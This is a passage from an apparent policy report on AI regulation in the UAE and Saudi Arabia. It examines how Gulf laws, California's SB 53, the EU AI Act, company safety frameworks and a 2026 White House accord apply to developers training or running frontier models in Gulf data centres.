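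On 8 December 2026 the UAE announced a federal decree-law on government use of AI. *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (The National, 2026) reports that people must review AI systems' decisions and recommendations, and that the systems may not take over the powers of public authorities. The decree-law meaningfully limits how officials use AI, but it applies to federal bodies as users. TII and MBZUAI belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, and G42 is a private company, so it probably does not affect how any of them trains a model.

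The UAE also plans a new data and AI authority, according to Zawya's *UAE to set up new data, artificial intelligence authority*. The announcement emphasised making government more efficient. It is unclear whether the authority will be able to test a model or block its release.

Saudi Arabia has a binding data protection law, fully enforceable since September 2024, under which SDAIA can fine companies. The kingdom's AI risk framework and its draft law on data embassies impose no known safety duties on developers. SDAIA would also be an awkward regulator of Humain's ALLaM models because it started the series.

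Most published safety tests of Gulf models have come from the models' developers. In 2023 the UAE and Saudi Arabia both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. No Gulf state was among the ten founding members of an international network of government AI safety institutes formed in November 2024. The UAE and Qatar have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, an international statement on AI, with the United States, Britain and others. Saudi Arabia is not among the signatories listed in The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).

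Anyone can download K2 Horizon, so foreign institutes can test it without an agreement with Abu Dhabi. But they can do so only after its release, when a bad result can no longer prevent that release. An agreement on testing before release would matter much more for a closed model that an Emirati developer kept on its own servers.

### Duties that follow a developer abroad

An American company that trains or runs models in the Gulf remains bound by several sets of obligations that do not apply to a company that only owns the building or the chips.

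| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own framework | That developer | Its own thresholds | The developer |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Frontier developers, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | State attorney general; up to $1 million a violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU | Extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
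| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies that signed | Signature | Voluntary, with outside auditors |

A company's own safety framework generally applies to its models wherever they are located. OpenAI's covers every frontier model it plans to release and significant changes in how it deploys an existing one. Its examples of such changes include letting customers retrain a model and publishing a model's weights, but not moving the weights to another country. OpenAI could reasonably decide that copying a model to Abu Dhabi does or does not need a new review.

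Anthropic's May 2025 policy was more explicit. It required Anthropic to document how it would meet its stricter standard for models that needed it, even in a partner's data centre. That would have applied to any such Claude model that Microsoft ran in the UAE. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy.

Some American security standards also look too weak for the Gulf. xAI's framework describes protection against a "motivated non-state actor", but the host state would be the most worrying potential thief at the Saudi data centre planned for xAI.

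California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and to report assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a frontier model. These duties depend on who developed the model, so they would apply to a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI would also have to send state officials regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, including at foreign sites. California could demand documents from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco but could not inspect a building in the UAE. The law's whistleblower protections might not cover an engineer based in Abu Dhabi, because courts generally presume that Californian employment law does not apply to work done entirely outside the state.

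The law's threshold is a larger weakness, because a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is not a "frontier model" under California's definition, however capable it is. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are below that threshold, and K2 Horizon was far below it. MBZUAI has an office in Sunnyvale, so a much larger successor could come under Californian law, though the state might struggle to enforce it against a foreign government's university.

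Europe's rules would affect Abu Dhabi's own developers sooner. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and making the weights available for download there can be enough. K2 Horizon was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and openly released models below that threshold are exempt from many of the ordinary duties. A successor trained with about four times the flagship's compute would exceed the threshold, and the cluster the institute apparently used for K2-V2 could complete such a run in about three months. The institute would then have to assess the model's serious risks, report incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft, even if it released the model openly.

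Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following its code of practice. Signatories agree to protect their models and the "physical infrastructure" behind them throughout a model's life. A signatory that sold a model in Europe and also ran it in Abu Dhabi would therefore have to satisfy European regulators that the model was adequately secured in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds both companies. A developer could avoid these obligations by not offering the model in Europe.

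Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed under the White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. The accord seems to bind companies wherever they operate, so an auditor could in principle examine how OpenAI protects weights in Abu Dhabi. Whether auditors will visit foreign sites probably depends on those standards and on the contracts the companies write.

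Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle were not among the six, although they can also bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence. Microsoft's absence matters most for now, because it already runs leading American models in the country. G42 has not joined either. If G42 becomes an American company by April 2027, the administration could ask it to accept the same auditors as OpenAI, which would provide the outside check G42 promised in 2025.
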